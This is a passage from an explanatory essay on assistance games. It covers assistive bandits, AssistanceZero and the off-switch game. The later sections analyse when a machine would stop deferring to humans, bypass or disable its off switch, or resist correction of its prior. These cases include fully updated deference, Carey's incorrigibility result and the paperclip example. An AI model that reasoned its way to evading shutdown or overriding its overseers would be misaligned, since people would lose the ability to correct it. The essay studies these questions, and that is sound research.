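bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10 percent error rate, the floor is 0.8 bits. With 1,024 options it is 8 bits, so someone who only ever answered yes or no would have to respond at least eight times. The same floor applies to the information that her requests carry about her own experiences. A machine that never lets her try enough arms cannot reach low regret, however clearly she expresses herself, because she has nothing to report.

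### What happened in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these results on a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds, where each arm's chance of paying 1 was a random number between 0 and 1. They simulated five kinds of learner and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network as a partner for each. The training program could use the simulated payouts to improve the network, but the network's only inputs were the requests and the pulls. They trained a sixth partner for a human who knows θ and picks the best arm except for random slips, then paired every partner with every human.

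The table gives the average change in total payout over 100,000 simulated games, compared with the human playing alone. For scale, a player who knew the best arm from the start would collect 40 on average, and one who pulled arms at random would collect 25.

| Simulated learner | How she chooses | Machine has the right model | Machine assumes she knows θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Best record 90% of the time, otherwise at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
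| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats after a payout, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each arm as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (UCL) | Favours uncertain arms, with random noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | Close to the best possible play | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The epsilon-greedy row shows most clearly that help can do harm. A machine that accounted for the player's learning improved her result, but one that assumed she was an expert lowered it by nearly 4 points, about a tenth of what she would have earned with perfect knowledge. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from help, as the theory predicts. With a machine that modeled it correctly, its regret fell to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help.

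The UCL player did better even with the machine built on the wrong assumption that she knew θ. This may be because her choices contain a lot of random noise, and a machine designed to allow for noise will filter some of it out. The Gittins player did worse with the machine under both models. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss under the correct model to imperfect training, since in theory a partner can always avoid harm by copying the player. The thesis supports that explanation, because in its 15-round version of the game the network trained with a Gittins player almost never intervened and did no harm.

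Modeling the human as a learner was not enough to help her reliably. The epsilon-greedy learner was worse off whenever her partner was trained on a wrong model of her, including the four in which she was another kind of learner. The partner trained for her helped all the imperfect learners, though less than the partners trained for them did. Thompson sampling and UCL each did very slightly better with one partner trained on a wrong model than with the partner trained on the right one, so small differences in these results probably reflect the training rather than the models.

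A separate test measured what a passive observer could infer from five requests. When the observer assumed that the human knew θ, its estimates were worse than its starting guess for three of the five learners. An observer with the correct model of each learner improved on the starting guess for all five, but only barely for Thompson sampling and UCL.

The researchers also tried a version in which the machine moves first and sees the human choose only if it gives up its own turn. The trained machines acted in three phases. They first pulled the arms evenly to give the human some experience, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally took over and pulled her apparent favourite. A machine trained for a human who knows θ skipped the first phase, much like the robot that copied the first morning's drink.

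### Real learners and biased learners

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple programs in place of people and that nobody has access to the true human policy. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), a study from the same Berkeley group, Pandya, Huang and colleagues had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. Participants named their choice, saw which machine an algorithm recommended, and then pulled whichever they liked.

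People changed their minds after seeing a recommendation in only about 4 percent of cases, but the recommendations influenced their later choices. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to reach the arms that the most successful algorithm would have recommended, while those who saw its recommendations took fewer than 2. How well an algorithm played alone was a poor guide to how well it worked with a person. Two algorithms whose regret differed by 1 point when they played alone produced teams whose regret differed by 6 points.

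Participants in this study fell into two groups that explored differently, and the algorithm that suited one group tended not to suit the other. This casts doubt on the theory's convenient assumption that the designer can specify how the human will respond. The study doesn't test whether a machine can infer what someone likes from her choices, because its algorithms worked directly from the payouts.

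People may also learn in a biased way. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a human who follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give small probabilities too much weight. Unlike the machine in the original model, theirs observes which type of payout occurred, though not what it is worth to the human. It is also given the exact form of her bias. It searches for values that, combined with this bias, would explain her choices, then picks the arm that looks best under those values with the bias removed.

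The benefit was small. When the risky arm was better, an unbiased player averaged 100.44 points, the biased human 81.98 and the assisted team 84.12. The machine closed about 12 percent of the gap, and the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the biased human's caution suited the game, so she scored 161.41 alone and 159.18 with the machine's help. Koller and colleagues could treat her caution as an error because they defined success as total payout. Outside a simulation, someone who accepts a lower average income in exchange for a steadier one may simply prefer it, and a machine could not determine from her choices alone whether to correct her.

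### Why little came of it

In 2026, Chan judged that nobody in AI safety had really built on the bandit paper. He attributes this mainly to assistance games as a whole never catching on. By 2022, the standard method was to train a reward model on people's judgments and then optimize a neural network against it. That method has no human acting alongside the machine and does not account for people being unsure what they want. Chan thinks the formal models were too hard to apply to large systems and did not yield many new ideas.

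He also criticizes the paper itself. He thinks the bandit may be too simple to capture much of interest, and that training the networks as black boxes leaves open how an engineer would build a model of human learning into a practical system. He would now replace several of the theorems with one modest test on real human data. But he still defends the central claim that people often learn their preferences by experience, and that a machine that ignores this can go wrong.

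Several groups outside AI safety have worked on closely related problems. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that watching someone learn has an advantage over watching an expert. An expert always pulls the best arm, so her choices don't show how much worse the others are, but a learner's early trials do. A better learner reveals less, though, because she pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds. The smallest possible error in estimating that arm's value shrinks with the square root of the number of pulls, so halving the error takes four times as many pulls. That could mean watching for 100 million rounds instead of 100.

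*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) tries to recover only the learner's current beliefs about the arms. Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without further information, her actions reveal nothing else about the rewards. Their method works while she is still exploring and choosing partly at random. Once she has settled on one arm, many beliefs would produce the same behaviour, and small errors in estimating her choice probabilities cause large errors in estimating her beliefs. An assistant that arrives after someone has formed her habits would face this difficulty.

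Commercial recommender systems face the same problem. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who discovers her taste by consuming what the system offers, rejects an item only when another is clearly better, and never reports how much she enjoyed anything. The system can still find her favourite, but to get the chance of error below δ, it needs a number of recommendations that grows with 1/δ. If it could observe her enjoyment, the number would grow with log(1/δ). Cutting the chance of error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the number by 100 in the first case and by 3 in the second.

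Research on chatbots also suggests that people may need help before they can say what they want. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. All of them asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature before stating a preference. They then gave an answer 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation. The researchers also built simulated shoppers who can state a preference only after the right kind of help. One language model found the right product 94.3 percent of the time when given the full list of preferences, but the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6 percent of the time after five turns of conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 percent in these conversations.

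A participant who names a preferred neckline after seeing three pictures may have discovered a taste or made one up. The simulated shopper in Saracay and colleagues has a target item from the start and never revises a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to draw out unformed wishes by offering options, acknowledges the same restriction. Its simulated users can discover only what they were already disposed to want, and they never backtrack. In a study with 75 people, the trained model left users more satisfied and saved them time, so it is useful whether they discovered their preferences or made them up.

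### How much of the knowledge assumption is left

Cooperative reinforcement learning and the assistive bandit do not require the human to know θ at the start. They still require her to observe each reward correctly after experiencing it, which the later paper by Ariely and colleagues calls into question. The model also relies on repetition. Someone can try ten breakfast cereals and return to the best, but she cannot choose a career or decide whether to have a first child that way. The bandit also has no changing environment, so in the model a snack is worth the same to her whether she is hungry or full.

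With those limits, the knowledge assumption can be relaxed within the mathematics of assistance games. The other three assumptions remain: θ exists before the first pull, it does not change, and the machine cannot alter it.

The condition that the human's taste is fixed matters more here than in the original game, because the best machines now decide what she gets to experience. The robot serves coffee on the first morning so that she can learn whether she likes it, and because the model treats her taste as fixed, the coffee can't change it. If drinking coffee for a month would give her a taste for it, a robot that served it for a month would be changing θ, which the model cannot represent.

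## What do the newest assistance games assume about people?

"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" showed in 2019 that a machine can help someone who is still discovering her tastes. Most work on assistance games since 2025 again assumes that the human knows θ, because it focuses on solving these games for tasks of realistic size, which nobody could do until recently. Researchers have made real progress, but whether it helps people who are unsure what they want depends largely on where each study gets its θ.

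### Building a house from a blueprint

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than twenty possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10^400. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A human and an assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human sees θ, the complete plan of a house, which gives the right block type for every position. Each correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

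A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this game. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan gets most blocks wrong, so the clearest lesson in its early training is to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero avoids the trap by separating the task of guessing the plan from the task of acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. From the history of the game, the network predicts the block at each position, the human's next action and the future reward, and it suggests moves for the assistant. The search then simulates many continuations and scores each step by averaging over the possible plans:

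R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ) · p(θ | h),

where h is the history up to and including the two actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7 percent.

The assistant also needs a simulated human to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two only pursued reward, one of them in a way that approximates noisy rationality. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built too fast, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these two did worst. Programs that imitated 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The team chose a hybrid that searches for reward, starting from the imitated behaviour. It finished 26 percent of a house in three minutes and 91 percent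 in twenty, while people finished 25 and 95 percent.

This is good evidence against the noisily rational formula as a description of how people build. But the five people in the recorded sessions saw the house as a transparent blueprint, so the better human model describes how people carry out a plan they can see.

The next comparison was between the assistance game and two assistants whose training imitated how companies train language models. The "pretrained" assistant predicted what a human builder would do next, much as code completion does. The "fine-tuned" assistant also learned from recordings of an expert human assistant.

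| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These figures again come from a simulated human. In the user study, 16 people each built one randomly chosen house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

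The participants did not choose their houses. They could look at the goal whenever they liked, and they had already built it once before the first measured round. The study's design therefore guarantees that θ exists, that the human knows it and that it does not change. The study provides a good deal of evidence on whether a machine can infer a detailed plan from someone's actions, but it did not test anyone who was still deciding what to build.

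The plans came from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Some of those builders may have settled on a roof only after the walls were up, but the game uses only their finished houses. Suppose one of them had worked with this assistant and broken the top row of a wall. She might be correcting the assistant, or she might have wanted a tall wall until she saw it. In both cases the assistant should lower the wall. But in the second case, her earlier actions belonged to a plan she has since dropped, and training only on fixed plans does not reward an assistant for discounting them. Testing the assistant with people who form or change their plans as they build would also require another measure of success, since there would be no blueprint to score the result against.

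Laidlaw and colleagues propose to train chatbots in the same way. A written task description would serve as θ, one language model would play a user who has read it, and another would judge the conversation against it. A variant for programming relaxes the assumption that the user knows θ. In it, θ is a set of tests that the code must pass, some of which are hidden from the user, so the assistant gains by finding bugs that she would never notice. This works because somebody else has written the hidden tests, but nobody has a comparable list of the things a person wants without realizing it.

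### A new preference every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds, each with its own preference θ, which seems closer to real life than a fixed θ. At the start of each round, the human observes the current θ and acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and learns how much reward the pair received. The machine in the assistive bandit could not observe the reward.

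Imagine someone who wants tea, coffee or juice each morning and can ask for it only by ringing a bell once or twice. She and the assistant have to settle on a code, and with two signals for three drinks, no fixed code can always work. The researchers measure success by

regret(T) = α · (reward of the best fixed code in hindsight) − (reward actually earned),

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They give learning rules for both players under which regret grows roughly like T^(3/4), or like √T if the two agree beforehand on a way to announce changes of code. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average shortfall over a million rounds is about 0.03 per round in the first case and 0.001 in the second. In the long run, then, the pair earns at least 63 percent of what the best fixed code would have earned.

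The 63 percent limit arises because choosing the best code is hard. Each response in the assistant's repertoire satisfies some preferences, and each further response adds less because it overlaps with the others. A classic covering problem is a special case of picking the best repertoire, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

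The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the human. She must observe θ exactly in every round, keep a record of all her earlier preferences, use that record to compute a joint plan for both players, and then carry out her half. The assistant learns its half by trial and error.

The model partly relaxes the assumption that preferences are fixed, since a sequence of θs could represent a slow drift from loud concerts to quiet dinners. But nobody in the model discovers or revises a preference. If the woman with the bell wants tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, Tuesday's θ doesn't imply that tea was a mistake, because Monday's θ alone determines what Monday's tea was worth. A person who revises her preferences has two opinions about the same outcome, and a helper has to decide which one counts. That conflict can't arise in the model, where each outcome belongs to one round and one θ.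 The woman can't discover a preference either, because she sees each θ in full before she acts.

The sequence of preferences must also be settled before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that dropping this condition destroys the guarantee. In the bell example, the best fixed code leaves out whichever drink she wants least often, so in hindsight it succeeds on at least two thirds of mornings. Now let an adversary choose each morning's preference after studying everything that has happened. For each signal, the assistant can favour at most one drink with a probability above one half. Two signals can cover only two drinks this way, so there is always some drink that the pair gets right at most half the time, and the adversary picks it. The pair then falls behind the best code by at least 1/6 per round forever. With N possible preferences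 and one signal fewer, the loss is at least

T · (N − 2) / (2N).

That bound uses the full reward of the best code as its standard. With three drinks, the argument does not rule out meeting the weaker 63 percent standard, because 63 percent of two thirds is less than one half. It does rule this out with five or more drinks, since 63.2 percent of four fifths is 50.6 percent.

The theorem excludes only a guarantee that holds for every possible way in which preferences could react to the machine. A guarantee may still exist for some particular way, since people whose tastes respond to a machine need not act like adversaries. A person who comes to like coffee because she keeps getting it, for example, is not trying to defeat her assistant. Regret is also an awkward measure here, because it compares codes on the same list of preferences, although another code might have led her to have different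 preferences. The human in the game is also assumed to always know what she wants, even against the adversary.

### Certainty after one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask how quickly a robot can identify a goal that the human already knows. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

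A robot that assumes she acts as if alone can get stuck. Someone who wants A must put her block at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either position. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under A. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, its new estimate is

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the estimate rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of B. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants A cannot get it.

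The proposed robot reasons a few steps further. It models a human who anticipates how the simpler robot, which makes some random errors, would respond to each move. If she wants B, opening on top is now better because it leaves the simpler robot in no doubt about her goal. With b = 0.2 and a moderate error rate (β = 1 for the robot), opening on top is worth 1.76 points to her and opening at the side 1.32. She will therefore choose the top, so a block at the side can only mean that she wants A. The more rational the proposed robot assumes the human to be, the closer it gets to certainty after one move, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the human can correct its course.

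This reasoning provably yields an optimal solution when every goal has its own signals and the human gives up nothing by signalling. The calculation then takes about as much work as planning for a known goal. The stationery example fails the second condition because the human gave up a little to signal. The evidence so far consists of the proofs and numerical results for the block example, with no user study.

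Since the human in this model knows her objective, the calculations leave out the possibility that she signals the wrong one. Suppose b is 0.2 and she asks for A but would be happier with B. The simpler robot ignores her signal and completes B, for 2 points, while the more responsive robot completes A, for 0. If she does want A, the scores are reversed. The responsive robot therefore does better on average if she is right more than half the time when she asks for A. But it is certain only because it assumes she is always right, so, like the machine in the stationery example, it cannot recover if she is wrong.

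### Features that people forget to show

People may also know what they want and fail to show it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that a person teaching a robot can attend to only a few things at once. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well clear of a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. Their method belongs to reward learning, where the robot first learns the reward and then acts, so it is not an assistance game in the strict sense. It does, however, change the human model that both approaches share:

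P(A) ∝ exp(Σₗ βₗ · wₗ · φₗ(A)).

Here P(A) is the probability that she prefers motion A to an alternative, φₗ measures one feature of the motion, such as distance from the laptop, and wₗ is how much she cares about that feature. The weights together make up θ. Each feature has its own rationality βₗ, and a value of zero means she ignored the feature, however much she cares about it.

The robot first sorts the features into those she taught well in her demonstrations, those she neglected, and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its conclusions about the second, and assumes weights near zero for the third. It then shows her pairs of motions and asks which she prefers, choosing the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the questions focus on them. The robot can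 also tell her which feature to think about.

In simulations with two tabletop tasks, this method beat standard preference learning by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 percent, appeared after four questions in one of twenty configurations, so the averages better indicate what a user could expect.

The researchers told the 12 participants in the user study the robot's four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid the person. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, not the participants, and neglected either the laptop or the person. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. After ten questions per task, the targeted questions and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. Explanations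 also lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, although participants did not significantly prefer having them.

Merker and colleagues address cases where the robot does not know what the human wants because her attention has lapsed. She knows that she wants hot coffee kept away from people, and she will answer correctly once reminded. Her demonstrations may leave out the same thing each time, so these errors may not average out. Still, a better model of the human and a well-chosen question can correct the robot's ignorance while keeping the assumption that she knows θ. A reminder would not help the woman in the stationery example, who was already thinking about paperclips but was wrong about their value.

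One participant commented that they were unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. The instructions specified what to avoid, but not how much extra distance from the laptop would justify tilting the mug slightly. People may have no settled answer to that, much as Ariely's students could rank annoyances but not price them. The study could not detect the lack of a settled answer, because it scored everyone against weights the researchers had chosen. The simulations had a related problem. When explanations kept directing attention to a single neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

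If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, she may have forgotten about it or may not care. The robot queries a language model ten times about whether a typical human would consider each feature necessary, and takes the majority answer. This is sensible for a common concern, such as hot coffee near a person. It works less well for someone who forgot to demonstrate an unusual concern, because the robot initially assumes that the concern hardly matters to her and rarely asks her about it.

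*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers another kind of ignorance, in which a person needs help because she cannot identify, on her own, the actions that would improve her situation. The opening version of the model takes her goals as given. It assigns her a single utility function that ranks every option and attributes her mistakes to random noise.

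## Will the machine still accept being switched off if the human may be wrong?

Someone who needs a machine's help to find the right action may also misjudge the actions it proposes, and may switch it off when it was about to help her. But her ability to switch it off is her main protection if it has misread her goals. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, whatever the goal is, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the machine's uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

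### Asking before acting

The game has one round. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U, which plays the part of θ, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- Act at once without consulting her, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. She either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

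Both players receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. The basic result is that waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Whatever value U has, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so the expected value of waiting is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better than either, because it keeps the gains and avoids the losses.

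Russell illustrates this with a robot, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice agrees, and she then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40 percent chance that Alice refuses, which saves her an average loss of 20.

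The result holds however confident the robot is, as long as it is not certain. But it requires Alice to know U and act on it. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. A robot that is certain of U loses nothing by waiting for a rational human, but it loses something on average if she might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that deference needs both uncertainty about what the human wants and confidence that she will choose accordingly.

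### When the human makes mistakes

They then replace the rational human with a noisily rational one, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

This is the two-option version of the earlier formula, with a higher β again meaning a more rational human (the paper itself uses the inverse). If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

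Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss from being overruled for reasons unrelated to U. If she decides by coin toss, the slope is zero, P(C) is one half, and waiting lowers the expected payoff by |μ|/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car, unlike the toddler, knows what it should do.

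A simpler example, which is original and not from the paper, shows where the balance tips. Suppose an action is worth +u with probability p, which is above one half, and −u otherwise. The human decides wrongly with probability e, whichever value is the true one. Acting yields

pu − (1 − p)u = (2p − 1)u.

If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, which yields

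p(1 − e)u − (1 − p)eu = (p − e)u.

Deferring is therefore better only if e is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot is wrong when it follows its own best guess. So the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring if e = 20% | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20u | 0.40u | 40% |
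| 75% | 0.50u | 0.55u | 25% |
| 90% | 0.80u | 0.70u | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98u | 0.79u | 1% |

The people who answered the same kidney-allocation questions several times departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. Inconsistency is not the same as error, but a robot that used those figures as the error rate e would stop deferring once its confidence passed a threshold between 80 and 94 percent.

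The human looks more dependable than this under noisy rationality, which assumes that she errs less when more is at stake. In the example, e would equal 1/(1 + exp(βu)), and deferring would be better whenever βu is greater than ln(p/(1 − p)). A robot that was 99 percent confident would still defer if βu were above 4.6, so it would consult her about anything important enough. This reason to defer disappears if she is mistaken about what she wants, because higher stakes do not correct a wrong idea of, for example, what a career would be like.

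Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the normal distribution and the noisily rational formula. She has only two options, so any kind of irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the worse one. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who, with that probability, has the opposite preferences. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, the probability f that she stops a good action, and the probability a that she allows a bad one. Waiting yields

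p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)aL.

(The theorem as printed has 1 − a in the last term, but the proof has a.) Acting yields pG − (1 − p)L, so it beats waiting when

pfG > (1 − p)(1 − a)L.

The human can err by stopping a good action or by approving a bad one. A robot whose goal is to serve her has a reason to bypass her only if it expects the first error. If she never stops a good action, f is zero and so is the left side. The robot then loses nothing by asking, even if she approves every bad action it proposes, because at worst it does what it would have done anyway.

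*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to options that the human cannot compare. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds cases with two machines in which deference increases as the human becomes less rational.

Keeping the robot very unsure makes it less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, even though it might seem safest. Suppose the evidence supports 90 percent confidence, but the designers hold the robot at 60 percent, and the human errs 30 percent of the time. The robot defers, and the pair earns 0.6u on average instead of the 0.8u it would have earned if the robot had acted. In their simulations, this loss rose more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

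### Fully updated deference

A robot that learns will become more confident, and the table shows that a more confident robot tolerates less human error. Suppose a robot can take the same action every morning, and the action's value never changes. The robot starts out 60 percent confident that the action is good, and the human errs 20 percent of the time. It asks, and she approves. She is four times as likely to approve if the action is good, so the odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1 and the robot's confidence rises to 86 percent. It now tolerates an error rate of only 14 percent, which is lower than hers, so it will stop asking after one answer if it considers only the next morning's payoff.

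Two more favourable signs of the same quality, such as remarks over breakfast, would bring the odds to 96:1. If she then changed her mind, she would have to object four times before the robot thought the action more likely bad than good. The robot treats θ as fixed, so it has to interpret her new opinion as a series of mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a more general version of this objection, known as fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that considers three utility functions equally likely. It starts to optimize the first, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be correct. It could now pursue a compromise between those two, or let the programmers switch it off and pursue their own aims. Suppose, using made-up scores,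 that the best compromise scores 50 out of 100 under either function, while people left to themselves would score 70 under the correct one. The machine then does better by shutting down, even though people are much worse at optimizing than it is.

But the machine may be able to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimize that one for a score of 100. Deferring was attractive only because people knew something the machine didn't, and it can learn that without giving them control. A machine that foresees this has a reason to evade the switch now, while it is still uncertain. The original game leaves this option out by making the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

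Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the machine believe that it will never learn which function is correct. The machine defers because it expects people to act well according to the correct function, so it must be able to learn something about that function by watching them. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to defer and would pursue the average of the remaining candidate functions.

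Defenders of assistance games reply that there is nothing wrong with the machine's behaviour if the model is right. A machine that has correctly learned everything relevant about a person's preferences will overrule her only when that is better for her by her own standards. It also has a strong incentive to be thorough first, since a mistake with permanent effects does far more harm than a delay. Arbital agrees that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to the right values once the machine had seen all the evidence, they could let it improve itself at any speed. The two sides disagree about whether designers can write such a prior, and about what the off switch is for. Yudkowsky wants it to protect people if the prior is wrong, which it cannot do if it works only when the prior is right.

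### When the machine's model is wrong

Ryan Carey developed this reply in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, first released in 2017. He dropped the assumption that the machine and the human have exactly the same payoffs, and showed that a programmer's mistake in the reward function can remove the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. This is misspecification, meaning that the machine's prior or its model of the human excludes the truth.

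Suppose Rob's candidate reward functions for Alice cover price, location and comfort, and this hotel does well on all three. The candidates omit the fact that her former husband manages it, and she refuses to stay there. Every candidate predicts that she would enjoy her stay, so Rob can only explain the refusal as an error. In the terms of the ±u example, p is 1 and Rob tolerates an error rate of zero. Asking her again is useless because, as in the stationery example, more evidence does not help.

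A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it may sincerely consult people about it, but their objections to the paperclips do not change its plan. To protect people, the machine's uncertainty has to cover whatever the designers got wrong, and they do not know in advance what that will be.

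An error in the prior need not lead to disaster. For example, people show in many ways that they want to stay alive, and a machine with a slightly wrong model of human behaviour should still learn this. Nobody has a good estimate of how wrong the model can be before the errors become dangerous. Arbital also argues that a machine would resist corrections to its prior for the same reason it would resist corrections to a fixed goal, since judged by its current prior, the corrected version would learn the wrong values.

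According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, the machine would instead need to treat its whole formula for learning values from people as possibly wrong, and so leave people able to correct it. It could not treat this doubt as just one more probability to average over. No one has yet expressed this goal in mathematics that a designer could use.

### What the machine knows and the human doesn't

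A perfectly rational human can lose the robot's deference too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, gave each player private information. In their example, an assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the payoffs are:

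| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she avoids the crash on version 1.0 and gets the full benefit on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

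Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks a user who sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she has less control but is better off by the game's own measure. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also reduce deference. A best solution in which it leaves every decision to her is guaranteed to exist only if it can tell her everything it has observed.

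Garber and colleagues also prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. In the original game that player is the human, because she knows U and the robot has no private information. But the woman who has never tasted durian might have an assistant with records of how thousands of people with similar tastes reacted to it. If she knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, then by the same theorem there is an optimal solution in which the assistant never asks her. The result that protected her control of the switch depended on her knowing her own preferences better than the machine did.

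### Deferring and learning

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether a machine that values information will therefore defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

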